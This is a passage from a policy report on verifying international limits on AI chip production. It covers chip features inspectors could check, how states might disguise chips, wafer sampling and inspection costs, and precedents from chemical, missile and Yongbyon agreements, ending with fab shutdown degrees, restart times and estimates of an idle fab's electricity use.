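| Die size | Often 700 to 850 mm², close to the most that a lithography machine can expose at once | Divide the processor into several small dies |
| Memory interface | Dense contacts for HBM, with 1,024 or more data lines per stack | Move the contacts to a separate die, or use ordinary memory |
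| Matrix-multiplication circuits | Large blocks of identical circuits | Present them as part of a graphics chip, or switch some off until later |
| Mask sets | A layout that matches a known AI chip | Use a new layout under a harmless product name |
| Sampled dies | High speed on AI calculations, or any of the features above | Lock the chip so that it runs slowly during tests |
| Packaging orders | A base with very dense wiring, and several HBM stacks | Use an ordinary package, or a packaging plant that nobody has declared |

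Some of these redesigns already exist for commercial reasons. AMD's MI300X, an AI processor from 2023, has eight computing dies of about 115 square millimetres each, roughly the size of a phone processor. Its HBM contacts are on separate dies underneath, so an inspector who relied on die size and memory contacts would miss the computing dies. In 2025 Qualcomm announced an AI card that uses the kind of memory found in phones instead of HBM, so an inspector who relied on HBM would miss it.

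Matrix-multiplication circuits are harder to leave out, because large AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The MI300X's computing dies have a combined performance density of about 23, more than eight times that of the phone processor's neural unit. A limit on density would cover these dies even if a limit on each die's total performance might not.

Such a limit would also catch powerful gaming chips. Their makers would lose sales, but the limit would deal with the risk, raised by Scher and Thiergart, that someone could pool many gaming chips for AI work. A state could still spread matrix circuits thinly over a larger area of silicon, but it would then need more wafers for the same computing power, which would make the violation easier to notice.

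Mask sets would give inspectors the earliest warning. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity Integrity of Hardware Supply Chains* describes how a design house sends a layout file to the fab, which uses it to make the masks. An agreement could require the fab to register each layout before production, but the fab would not have to hand over the file. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* how an owner can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that is calculated from a file but reveals nothing about the file's contents. If the owner later changed the file, the code would no longer match.

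With registered layouts, inspectors could pick a small region at random, ask to see that part of the file, and compare it with the mask or a finished die. A state that redesigned a forbidden chip would have to register the new layout or use unregistered masks. It would also have to pay for the redesign, which usually takes more than a year for an advanced chip.

### Following a wafer through an inspected fab

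Baker sets out a full inspection system for AI chips, based mostly on methods that nuclear inspectors have used. He offers it to show that reliable checks are possible, not as a policy proposal. The system is meant to find AI chips that a state has hidden or altered. A fab that also makes phone processors would need an extra check on what kind of chip each wafer carries.

Before production starts, the owner reports every important machine and the layout of the building. Inspectors walk through with the floor plan to look for secret rooms, a method nuclear inspectors call design information verification. They also search for undeclared machines, while colleagues watch the exits so that nobody can move a machine into a room the inspectors have already checked.

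Wafer codes and suppliers' records show what enters the line, and instruments on the lithography machines, or on their power supply, count the wafers that pass through. In a mixed fab, the instruments should also record which mask each machine used, because a wafer count alone would not distinguish AI chips from phone chips.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine a sample of wafers partway through production. Matrix circuits are easier to see then because the upper layers of wiring do not yet cover them. On a finished wafer, a laboratory would have to strip the wiring off a die or look through the silicon from behind with infrared light.

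How many wafers inspectors need to examine depends on how many the fab has misreported. Baker gives a formula for random samples:

sample size = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of forbidden items and N is the total. Suppose a fab ships 47,000 wafers a month and reports 500 wafers of AI chips as phone chips. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to examine about 215 wafers. If the chips were redesigned so that inspectors recognised only half of the forbidden wafers they saw, they would have to examine about 430, which is still less than 1 percent of the fab's monthly output.

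After the last layer, the fab tests the wafers, and each AI die gets an identity that stays with it. Many chips can store a secret digital key as this identity, but experts disagree about how well such keys resist theft. Harack and colleagues mention a simpler method for finished packages, which is to cover part of each one with glitter glue and photograph the pattern. The pattern is random, so it would be very hard to copy.

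Portal monitors at the gates check that no undeclared chips leave and no undeclared machines, machine parts or building materials enter. Cameras and satellite positioning devices track the chips to the packaging plant and then to a data centre. There, inspectors choose chip identities at random and ask to see the matching chips, to confirm that they are present and look for tampering. Baker suggests a minimum storage time at each stop, so that an owner cannot always claim to have just shipped the chips that inspectors want to see.

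Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. At least two would detect an attempt to make or divert the chips, at least two more would detect their storage or use, and another consists of interviews and tips from employees. He counts three layers against tampering, which are inspections, cameras and human sources. Based on judgement rather than tests, he expects several of the methods to detect at least 90 percent of attempts.

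The layers are also less independent in a mixed fab than their number suggests. If a fab reports a wafer of AI chips as phone chips, the wafer accounts will still balance, and the machine counters and the gate will register the right number of wafers. Only a check of the masks or the dies, or a tip from an employee, would reveal the false report. Inspectors there should therefore spend more effort on sampling than on counting.

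### What the inspections would cost

Baker compares the cost of inspecting AI chips with what states already accept from the IAEA.

| Measure | Nuclear inspections | AI chips | Main assumptions for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | No total given | 100 to 1,000 large data centres, and fewer than 20 modern fabs at each major chipmaker |
| Items examined a year | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 | 2.5 billion chips exist, a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detection |
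| World output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% | Each examined chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and AI chips produce the whole world's output |

He concludes that the direct costs would be less than ten times those of nuclear inspections, and possibly lower than them, but warns that his calculations are extremely rough. Several assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, he assumes that AI chips produce the whole world's output and that there are 2.5 billion of them, far more than existed when he wrote.

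The number of visits looks manageable. If TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each have fewer than 20 modern fabs, visiting every fab monthly would take fewer than 960 inspections a year, a third of the IAEA's total.

The interruption estimate is weaker evidence for fabs, because it covers chips in data centres. Baker assumes that inspectors can measure a fab's output without stopping production and acknowledges that costs could otherwise be much higher. Nuclear plants tend to shut down for their yearly inventory, which can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks at a large plant. A practical system for fabs would have to work during production. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, worth an assumed $15,000 each when finished, would lose about $25 million of output for every day it stopped. It might also have to scrap some unfinished wafers, because certain steps must follow one another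 within hours.

### Whether a chip is genuine and how many exist

A separate body of research covers how to check that a chip matches its intended design. Companies and armed forces worry that a fab could secretly add circuits that leak data or disable a device. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) consider it infeasible to inspect a finished chip comprehensively, and look for ways to protect the layout before it reaches the fab.

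In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2026 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues examine possible attacks from a chip's design through to its manufacture. They find that no existing countermeasure gives enough protection alone, so they recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share data without revealing trade secrets, because chipmakers disclose so little about their work.

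Finished chips are difficult to check. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart does not show that the next one is safe.

These limits matter most if an agreement depends on features inside the chip, such as a circuit that reports its location, and less for a cap on production. To decide whether a die is an AI chip, inspectors need to see its large blocks and memory contacts and can ignore most of the individual transistors. They can also destroy a few samples. A state that wanted an illegal stock of AI chips would have to make thousands, so random checks would have a good chance of finding some. Harack and colleagues point out that sampling fails when a single altered chip is enough to defeat a security system.

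If a fab illegally made 24,000 extra H100s with the proper masks, every one would pass a test of authenticity. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) lists such overproduction as a separate problem from cloning and tampering. In split manufacturing, one fab makes the transistors and a second, more trusted fab adds the wiring. If rival states each ran one of the two fabs, neither could finish extra chips of that design without the other. However, they would have to share very sensitive production details, and moving half-finished advanced wafers between fabs would probably lower yields.

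Industry records would help an inspector confirm where a declared chip came from, but they also would not help find an unrecorded one. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* reports a talk in which an AMD employee proposed using digital signatures to link every stage of a chip's life, from the raw wafer to the finished device. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes how factories can collect the identities of individual devices and attach certificates to them.

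### What a fab's owner would want to hide

The main objection to inspecting working fabs is that it could expose trade secrets. Harack and colleagues note that companies such as TSMC and NVIDIA keep their lead partly through such secrets. They expect firms and governments to strongly oppose mutual checks of advanced chip production unless someone finds a way to protect them.

A fab's most valuable secrets are probably its recipes, meaning the temperatures, gases, times and machine settings for each of hundreds of steps. A rival could also learn from the number and arrangement of machines, the yield, and the faults that engineers are trying to fix. The building's design can also be sensitive. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with taking the plans of a Samsung chip plant in order to build a copy in China.

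Inspections could also expose customers' secrets. A die sample could reveal an unreleased product, and order volumes could show how well an existing one is selling. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for sales and inventory figures during the 2021 chip shortage, TSMC responded but withheld information about individual customers. Some fabs also make military chips, which a government would be even less willing to show to foreign inspectors.

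The inspection methods differ in how much they reveal about a fab. Monitoring the gate shows roughly how much the fab ships. A counter on a lithography machine adds details about the production process, and a walk through the building reveals its layout. Baker considers inspecting the machines to confirm that they put the required features into chips, but warns that this could disrupt production and raise greater secrecy concerns than examining the chips afterwards.

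### Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical companies had similar fears about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. For challenge inspections, the treaty addresses these fears through managed access, a set of rules that let the owner hide some things while showing that they are harmless. The owner may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and offer inspectors a random selection of rooms. It may also limit chemical analysis to testing whether relevant substances are present. If the owner refuses access to something, it must make a reasonable effort to prove in another way that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation.

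The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can set its analysis instruments to report only matches with a list of relevant chemicals, so inspectors do not learn what else a plant makes. A similar instrument for fabs might photograph a die and report only its area, its type of memory contacts and the share of it covered by matrix circuits. The fab's staff could handle the wafers, and inspectors would never see the image. Both sides would have to trust the instrument, and nobody appears to have built one for this purpose.

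In the years before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 241 routine inspections of the chemical industry a year. But no member has requested a challenge inspection, so the strongest version of managed access is untested in a real dispute. Members have preferred to handle disputes by other means. By 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons and had resolved only seven. The United States limited access when it accepted the convention, by barring inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

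The comparison is also technically weak, because a forbidden chemical has a fixed structure that an instrument can recognise, whereas a designer can change an AI chip to fall outside a definition. A chip-inspection instrument would need regular updates to its list of suspicious features, and each update could start a new argument about what inspectors may see.

### The missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

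The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with a problem much like that of a mixed fab. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which came from the same plant in Votkinsk, Russia. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside. American inspectors therefore monitored the gates at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, that had made parts of the banned Pershing II.

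Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or stage, patrolled the fence, and at Votkinsk could look inside up to eight missile canisters a year. They did not enter the production halls. Each side could also inspect other declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five.

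The Americans also installed an X-ray machine at Votkinsk to measure the missiles inside their canisters. Soviet officials worried about what else the images might reveal, and the two sides argued over how to operate it. In March 1990, the plant reportedly shipped three missiles without letting the inspectors X-ray them. The governments soon agreed on the rules, and the inspections continued. Harack and colleagues credit such equipment for the treaty's success and note that its development began years before the signing. Instruments for inspecting fabs may also need years of development before an agreement is signed.

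Portal monitoring under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under a later treaty, START I, but New START, which replaced it, did not provide for permanent monitors at missile plants. The arrangement protected both countries' production secrets for many years, including after the Soviet Union collapsed.

A fab's gate would be much harder to monitor than Votkinsk's. Votkinsk shipped dozens of missiles a year, each needing a railway wagon or a large truck, while the hypothetical fab ships 47,000 wafers a month. Cut from their wafers, 24,000 large AI dies would take up about 15 litres and weigh around 35 kilograms, so a few employees could carry them out over several days. Monitors would therefore have to check bags, rubbish and small parcels as well as trucks, and screen thousands of workers at every change of shift. Fabs already restrict what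 employees carry in and out, but letting a rival state's inspectors search those employees would be a larger demand.

Even perfect monitoring at a plant's gate covers only that plant. The cruise missile that later led the United States to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty came from a different manufacturer. Baker reports that the United States made the accusation about five years after the missile's development began. He still counts this as a partial success, because five years after the first accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. A five-year delay would be far more dangerous with AI chips, since even the small secret line of 1,000 wafers a month could make about 700,000 good dies in that time.

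## Ways to take a fab out of production

Inspectors don't have to judge what kind of chip a stopped fab makes, but they do have to know how soon it could restart. That depends on how it was stopped. The owner might stop feeding in wafers and leave everything else running, or might demolish the building. No state seems to have closed an advanced fab under an agreement, so the evidence on restart times comes from industrial accidents and commercial closures, and the evidence on how states reverse a closure comes from a North Korean nuclear site and from chemical weapons plants.

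### Five degrees of shutdown

The running costs and restart times in this table are rough estimates for the hypothetical fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, assuming the owner can still hire staff and buy materials.

| Degree | Steps | Main hazards | Running cost a year | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new wafers | Finish, store or scrap the wafers on the line; keep the cleanroom and machines on | Toxic gases stay on site | About $110 million | 10 to 17 weeks, or days with stored unfinished wafers |
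| Machines powered down | Flush gas pipes, drain acids, switch off machines in order | Gas leaks, corrosion, dust | About $20 million | 4 to 9 months |
| Key parts removed | Take out optics and light sources, then store or destroy them | Contamination of the optics | About $20 million, plus storage | 6 to 12 months with the parts, years without |
| Machines removed | Clean, dismantle and ship every important machine | Toxic residues in machines and pipes | A few million dollars | 1 to 2 years with the machines, much longer without |
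| Building converted or demolished | Strip out the cleanroom, then reuse or knock down the building | Contaminated dust and waste | Little or none | 2 to 3 years with the machines, much longer without |

In the mildest form of shutdown, the owner has to finish, scrap or store the roughly 150,000 wafers already on the line. Finishing them would take up to 17 weeks and, if a tenth of them carried AI processors, would yield about 720,000 good AI dies. Scrapping them all would waste more than $1 billion, assuming a finished wafer is worth $15,000 and an unfinished one is worth half that on average. Storing them would cost the owner the least. Wafers are stable enough at many points in the process to keep for a long time in dry nitrogen. But this is the worst option for the verifier, because an owner with a store of nearly finished wafers could have chips within days of reopening.

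Keeping an idle fab's cleanroom running costs little compared with the value of the lost production. Suppose the fab normally draws 60 megawatts and still needs 40 when its machines are idling. At $100 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost $35 million a year, and 500 remaining staff at $150,000 each would cost another $75 million. Together, that is a little over 1 percent of the $9 billion of wafers the fab would otherwise make in a year. The owner's machines would also lose value while idle. Western Digital (2023), an American maker of memory and hard drives, reported $200 million of charges for underused capacity in a single quarter, even though its plants were still operating.

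Powering down the machines takes more care. Fabs use silane, which can ignite on contact with air, and arsine, which is deadly in small amounts. Staff have to close the cylinders, flush the pipes with nitrogen and drain the acids, and they need working gas alarms and exhaust scrubbers until they finish. Vacuum pumps that cool with residue inside may seize. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two fabs in Austin, Texas, normally takes about a week to idle one of them safely and two more weeks to restart it. After several idle years, staff would also have to replace hardened seals, retest every machine and then wait a full production cycle for the first chips. A restart would then seem more likely to take four to nine months than two weeks.

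Removing key parts makes a fab take longer to restart only if the owner cannot easily replace them. Vacuum pumps would be a poor choice because many companies sell them. The projection optics and light sources of the lithography machines would be better choices. Inspectors would have to remove them from the immersion DUV machines as well as the EUV machines, since a fab can make AI chips with DUV alone.

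What happens to a fab's machines matters more than whether the building is demolished. The machines account for most of a fab's cost, and a new fab takes less than two years on average to build and start up. A state that demolished a fab but stored its machines could resume production sooner than one that kept the building and destroyed the machines. Satellite images would clearly show the demolition but might not show the machines being removed.

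### How quickly fabs recover from accidents

Several large fabs have stopped without warning in recent years, and their owners published enough to show how long recovery took.

| Fab and date | Cause | Reported loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Winter storm cut power and water | 71,000 wafers affected, $270–360 million | 90 percent of normal production after about six weeks |
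| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | Fire in a copper-plating machine | 23 machines affected | Restart after 29 days, full production after 97 |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, Yokkaichi and Kitakami, January 2022 | Contaminated material | About 7 exabytes of Western Digital's memory supply | Normal operations after about a month |
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake | About $92 million after insurance | All machines within three days |
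| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Earthquake | About $160 million after insurance | Two days at its advanced fab in Tainan |

Samsung had some notice of the power cut in Austin. The company said it had taken measures to protect its equipment and the wafers in production, according to Fortune (2021). Evertiq reported that the research firm TrendForce expected the fab to need at least a week to return to full operation. The recovery took far longer, with production reaching 90 percent only on 31 March, according to *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021).

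NXP's account of the same storm shows why such a recovery is slow. The company lost electricity, gas and most of its water on 15 February. When the utilities returned late in the month, staff first had to restore the safety systems and test the air for gases, and others could not enter the cleanrooms until 27 February. They then had to power up nearly 1,000 machines in each fab and measure the dust on every one. The cold had also burst copper pipes in the air-handling units, so workers cut through the roof and lifted the units out with a crane. In mid-March, NXP was still checking that the buildings were safe. An owner who planned a closure would drain the pipes first and avoid much of this damage.

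The fire at Naka, in Japan, is the best test of what happens when a fab loses machines. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) reports that production resumed on 17 April at just under 10 percent of capacity, and that the company expected to replace 17 of the 23 affected machines by the end of that month. It hoped to reach full capacity by the end of May, but reached only 88 percent because the last machine, which grinds wafers flat, did not arrive until 27 May, even though toolmakers were trying to help (Renesas, 2021). Full production returned on 24 June, and Renesas expected shipments to take about four weeks more (*UPDATE 10*, 2021).

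Contamination can stop a fab without damaging the building. Evertiq's *Kioxia's production returns to normal after contamination* (2022) dates the contamination at two Japanese memory plants to late January. Western Digital (2022) said that operations returned to normal in late February, but that its supply would be reduced over two quarters as the plants returned to full output. Armstrong (2022) reports that the plants closed for only two weeks, but that the closure reduced world output of this kind of memory by 13 percent that quarter.

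When a power disruption stops a fab, much of the loss comes from ruined wafers. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* describes a voltage drop of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba memory fab in 2010. The plant was back in full operation after two days, or about 2 percent of a quarter, but reportedly lost 20 percent of the quarter's production.

TSMC's fabs recovered fastest because they kept their power and trained staff were ready. After the 2024 earthquake, over 70 percent of the machines were working within ten hours and the EUV machines were undamaged, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). In January 2025, the advanced Fab 18 was fully operational again in two days, while the timetable for the older Fab 14 remained uncertain. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) cites press estimates that the two fabs together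 lost more than 55,000 wafers. TSMC (2025) confirmed only that it had scrapped "a certain number" of wafers.

These accidents give a rough minimum for the time it takes to bring machines back after a sudden stop. Recovery took days if the power stayed on, weeks if it failed, and about three months if machines burned. The accidents are much weaker evidence about a closure that lasts for years, because the companies all still had their staff, their suppliers, waiting customers and unfinished wafers on the line. They don't show whether a company could get its engineers back after five years, or whether anyone would still make the spare parts.

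### Fabs that closed for good

Commercial closures last longer, but other chipmakers often buy the machines and put them back into production. The German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009. Texas Instruments bought the machines from Qimonda's Virginia plant for $172.5 million and installed them in Richardson, Texas, in a fab building that had stood empty since 2006. It was making chips there by late 2010. In 2011, another German chipmaker, Infineon, bought Qimonda's cleanroom and remaining machines in Dresden to make power chips.

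If an agreement required fabs to close but had no rules for their machines, a state might publicly close an old fab and use its tools to equip a secret one. The machine register would therefore have to cover closed fabs too.

The Renesas plant at Kofu, in Japan, is a rare example of a fab that reopened after many years. It closed in October 2014. In May 2022, Renesas announced plans to spend 90 billion yen, then about $700 million, to make power chips there on larger wafers. Operations began in April 2024, almost two years after the announcement, and mass production was due to follow in 2025. Reusing the old building apparently saved little time compared with building an average new fab. But Kofu needed new machines and Renesas was in no hurry, so a government that had kept the old machines could reopen a fab faster.

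### What happens to staff and spare parts

A closed fab becomes harder to restart as its staff leave. The company can keep its written recipes, but engineers constantly adjust them for small differences between machines, and much of that knowledge is never written down. In the first year or two, the owner could probably rehire most of the staff. After five years, many would have retired or moved to other work, and the process might be new to their replacements. TSMC's trouble in Arizona suggests that even a successful chipmaker cannot quickly train a new workforce.

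Former employees also create a risk, because the operators of a secret fab would want to hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar programme for chip engineers would be easier to run, since ordinary fabs could employ many of them. But working there would keep their skills fresh, and anyone trying to reopen a fab could recruit them.

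Usable spare parts can also become hard to find. Rubber seals harden in storage, and the control computers of older machines need components that nobody makes any more. If only a few fabs closed, toolmakers would continue to supply the others and could help a closed fab restart. If every advanced fab closed, toolmakers would lose most of their customers for advanced machines, and some might stop making parts for those machines. Restarting any fab would then take longer, even if inspectors had removed nothing.

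If the United States and China powered down their fabs in the same way, the American side could probably restart sooner. The United States could call on ASML, Carl Zeiss and Tokyo Electron through its allies, whereas China would depend on younger companies. China might therefore demand that the American side remove more parts, or might refuse any shutdown that took long to reverse.

### Easy to reverse or slow to restart

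Barnett and colleagues write that anyone designing a halt must consider whether it can be reversed "once safety is assured" and whether governments would accept it. These are closely connected, because a government is more likely to accept a halt if it can resume production when the danger has passed or the other side cheats. Owners would also object less to a pause than to the destruction of machines worth billions of dollars. A shutdown that only stops new wafers could begin the day after an agreement, since nothing would have to be dismantled first.

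But the owner of a fab that can restart quickly can also break the agreement quickly. Suppose other states would notice a restart after one month and need three more months to respond effectively. If the fab could deliver chips in four months, they would have no time to spare. Once back at full production and normal yield, the hypothetical fab could make 2.4 million good AI dies a month, more than Huawei hopes to make in all of 2026. Fear of such a breakout could also make the halt unstable, since each government might want to restart first.

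A shutdown could combine the two aims by making a restart quick if all sides agree and slow if they do not. Inspectors could remove the optics from a fab's lithography machines and store them in a third country, under seals that neither side could break without the other noticing. The fab might reopen within a year if all sides consented, but otherwise the owner would have to replace the optics. This would be slow because Carl Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors for one EUV machine, and a fab of this size would need between 6 and 18 of them, based on the earlier ceilings for a single machine.

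Storing a fab's EUV mirrors in another country has practical problems. Nobody seems to have stored EUV mirrors for years and then reinstalled them, and it is unclear who should pay if the owner finds them damaged. In a crisis, both sides would put pressure on the country holding them. Inspectors would also have to find any spare optics the owner had kept. Even so, North Korea's experience suggests that holding the parts elsewhere would give better protection than leaving them in a storeroom at the fab.

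### Disabling Yongbyon, 2007–2008

In October 2007, North Korea agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to disable its main nuclear site at Yongbyon. The site had a small reactor, a plant that made reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant that separated plutonium from the used fuel. In return, North Korea was to receive political concessions from the United States and the equivalent of a million tons of fuel oil. The agreement left permanent dismantlement for later.

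Disablement was meant to make a restart "more difficult, but not impossible", according to a report by the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, quoted in Lewis (2008). At the reprocessing plant, for example, workers cut two of the four steam lines and removed the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel rods. They also removed the motors from the crane and doors that let the rods in. At the reactor, they began to unload the 8,000 rods, and in June 2008 they blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras.

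North Korea adjusted the pace of the disablement work to the aid it received. Its officials told an American delegation in February 2008 that they were slowing down because the fuel oil was late, according to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). Hecker, a member of the delegation, concluded that the leadership had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other parties kept their promises, but had left itself a way to restart if they did not. He estimated that returning to the old rate of production would take 6 to 18 months, depending on how much of the disablement was complete.

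The work stopped over a dispute about verification. The United States would not take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism until the two sides had agreed how to check North Korea's nuclear declaration, and North Korea rejected inspections of undeclared sites. In mid-August, North Korea halted the work with 8 of the 11 agreed steps complete (Crail, 2008, *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*). In September, it moved equipment out of storage and had the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant.

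American officials had claimed that reversing the full set of steps would take at least a year. They and Hecker now estimated that reversing the steps at the reprocessing plant would take between a few weeks and a few months. The plant was the least disabled part of the site because workers had disabled only the section where fuel entered, and most of the rest contained dangerous radioactive waste. Toxic gas left in a fab's pipes could give the owner a similar reason to keep equipment in place, so inspectors should have hazardous materials removed early.

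Arms Control Wonk's *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008) cautioned at the time that the reversal was limited. North Korea resumed disablement that October, after Washington removed it from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. But in April 2009 it expelled the inspectors and restarted reprocessing, and it said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 spent fuel rods by the end of August.

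The reactor stayed closed for longer. In April 2013, North Korea announced that it would restart it, which experts expected to take about six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. Satellite images showed steam by the end of August. The operators had not rebuilt the cooling tower, whose removal had been the most spectacular step in the disablement. They had instead connected the reactor to pumps that drew water from the river.

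An earlier closure shows the importance of maintenance. North Korea shut the reactor under a 1994 agreement but was allowed to maintain it. When that agreement collapsed in December 2002, the reactor was running again within about two months, after eight years idle. Two larger reactors that were under construction in 1994 were not maintained, and Hecker thought in 2008 that neither could be saved. *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities*, a working paper from the United States Institute of Peace, reports that at least one government in the later talks wanted a ban on maintenance to count as disablement. An agreement on fabs should specify which maintenance an owner may carry out. Keeping gas alarms working is necessary for safety, while changing the seals in an idle etcher mainly preserves the ability to restart.

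Yongbyon could produce only about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year after a restart, so other governments had time to negotiate. A large fab could produce a dangerous number of chips in its first month, so partially disabling it in the same way would be riskier.

### Destroying or converting chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons production plants, which goes well beyond disabling them. A member must first close every plant within 90 days of joining by disconnecting the production equipment from its controls and utilities, sealing the pipes with metal plates, and blocking road and rail access for heavy vehicles. It must start destroying the plants within a year. The original members had ten years from 1997 to finish.

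The Chemical Weapons Convention distinguishes specialised equipment, such as the reactors that made the chemical agent, from standard equipment found throughout the chemical industry. A member state normally has to destroy both kinds, along with the buildings, at a plant that made the agents themselves. It may instead ask to convert the plant to peaceful use, in which case it must destroy the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the building from an ordinary chemical plant. The converted plant must be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter the site at any time.

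Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons production plants, and the OPCW has confirmed that they destroyed 74 and converted 23. The first stage, disabling the equipment, can be quick. In Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, personnel used cutting torches and angle grinders while inspectors watched, and made the declared production equipment unusable within about a month. Destroying the buildings, which included aircraft hangars and underground structures, took until 2018.

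This is a better record than Yongbyon's, partly because most members of the convention had already decided that chemical weapons were no longer worth keeping, and Syria acted under the threat of American air strikes. North Korea still wanted a nuclear deterrent and used each step to bargain for the next. It also helped that nobody could restore a Syrian mixing vessel by fetching a part from storage, whereas North Korean workers could put their machinery back together.

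Destroying a fab would probably gain more time than destroying a chemical plant, because chemical weapons can be made with far simpler equipment. But a state could destroy every declared fab and still have machines, wafers or finished chips elsewhere. Investigators found that Syrian forces used sarin and chlorine after Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, and the OPCW still doubts that the country declared everything.

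Conversion suits fabs in some ways, since power chips and many sensors need only coarse patterns that older lithography machines can print. A converted fab could keep its workers and most of its ordinary machines, while inspectors removed the EUV and immersion DUV machines. However, it would also keep the cleanroom, stiff floor and gas supply, which ordinary chips also need. It could easily meet the convention's test of being no more convertible than other civilian factories, because many of those factories would be fabs too. An agreement would need a stricter test, such as a minimum restart time, which engineers from both sides would estimate with the advanced lithography machines gone.

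## Confirming a shutdown from outside the fence

A government that has agreed to close its fabs may not want foreign inspectors inside them, so other states would first try to confirm the closures from outside. Barnett and colleagues propose using satellite images and electricity monitoring, but they do not say how much either signal changes when a fab stops. Nobody appears to have published a test on an idle fab. The best evidence comes from surveys of energy use in working fabs and from a satellite study of nuclear plants. These suggest that outsiders could often tell when a large fab had switched its machines off, but not when it had left them on and stopped making chips.

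### How much power an idle fab needs

*The chip industry's dirty little secret* (Lev-Ram, 2024) reports that large fabs can draw about 100 megawatts (MW). A simple estimate is that half of this powers the machines and half powers building services such as ventilation and cooling. If the owner stopped the machines but kept the cleanroom clean, the load would then fall to about 50 MW.

Surveys support the even split of power between process machines and the rest of the fab, but not the conclusion. Semiconductor Digest's *Strategies for energy reduction in semiconductor manufacturing* (2008) reports surveys by ISMI, an industry research consortium, in which process machines used 40 to 50 percent of a fab's power in both 1997 and 2007. By 2011 their share was over 50 percent, and the next largest users were the chillers and the production of nitrogen and other bulk gases, according to Semiconductor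 Digest (2012). A survey by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, also put the machines' share at over 40 percent. But much of the remaining power is used to support the machines. Chillers, for example, remove the machines' heat, so an owner who switched the machines off would need far less cooling.

A division into three parts is more useful. Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab* gives figures from Andreas Neuber of the toolmaker Applied Materials and his colleagues. The machines use 44 percent of the energy, support equipment such as vacuum pumps and exhaust treatment uses 40 percent, and the building uses 17 percent, including ventilation and water purification. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

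When a fab stops feeding in wafers, most of this equipment keeps running. Semiconductor Engineering reports that *Semiconductors and sustainability* (Branham, 2008) found that most support components at a fab belonging to the American company Analog Devices ran all the time, whether or not the machine they served was processing wafers. In measurements from 2000, some machines drew almost as much power when idle as when working. But new vacuum pumps can cut their consumption by 30 percent when idle, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Fabs have been slow to use such power-saving modes because the next wafers may arrive at any moment and a change in conditions could spoil them.

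The load of a stopped fab is the sum of what each part still uses:

idle load = machine load × fraction still on + support load × fraction still on + building load × fraction still on

The table applies this to a 100 MW fab. It assumes that older machines draw 80 percent of their normal power when idle and newer ones 40 percent, and that all support equipment can match the new pumps' 30 percent saving.

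| State of the fab | Machines (MW) | Support (MW) | Building (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 44 | 40 | 17 | About 100 |
| No wafers, older equipment idling | 35 | 40 | 17 | 92 |
| No wafers, newer equipment in low-power modes | 18 | 28 | 17 | 63 |
| Machines off, cleanroom on | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Machines and cleanroom off | 0 | 0 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

The simple estimate of 50 MW is therefore too low for a fab with idling machines and too high for one with its machines off. Even 17 MW is probably more than a fab needs to keep its cleanroom clean while the machines are off, since the fans that recirculate cleanroom air used only 3.9 percent of the power in the 300-millimetre fabs that ISMI surveyed in 2007.

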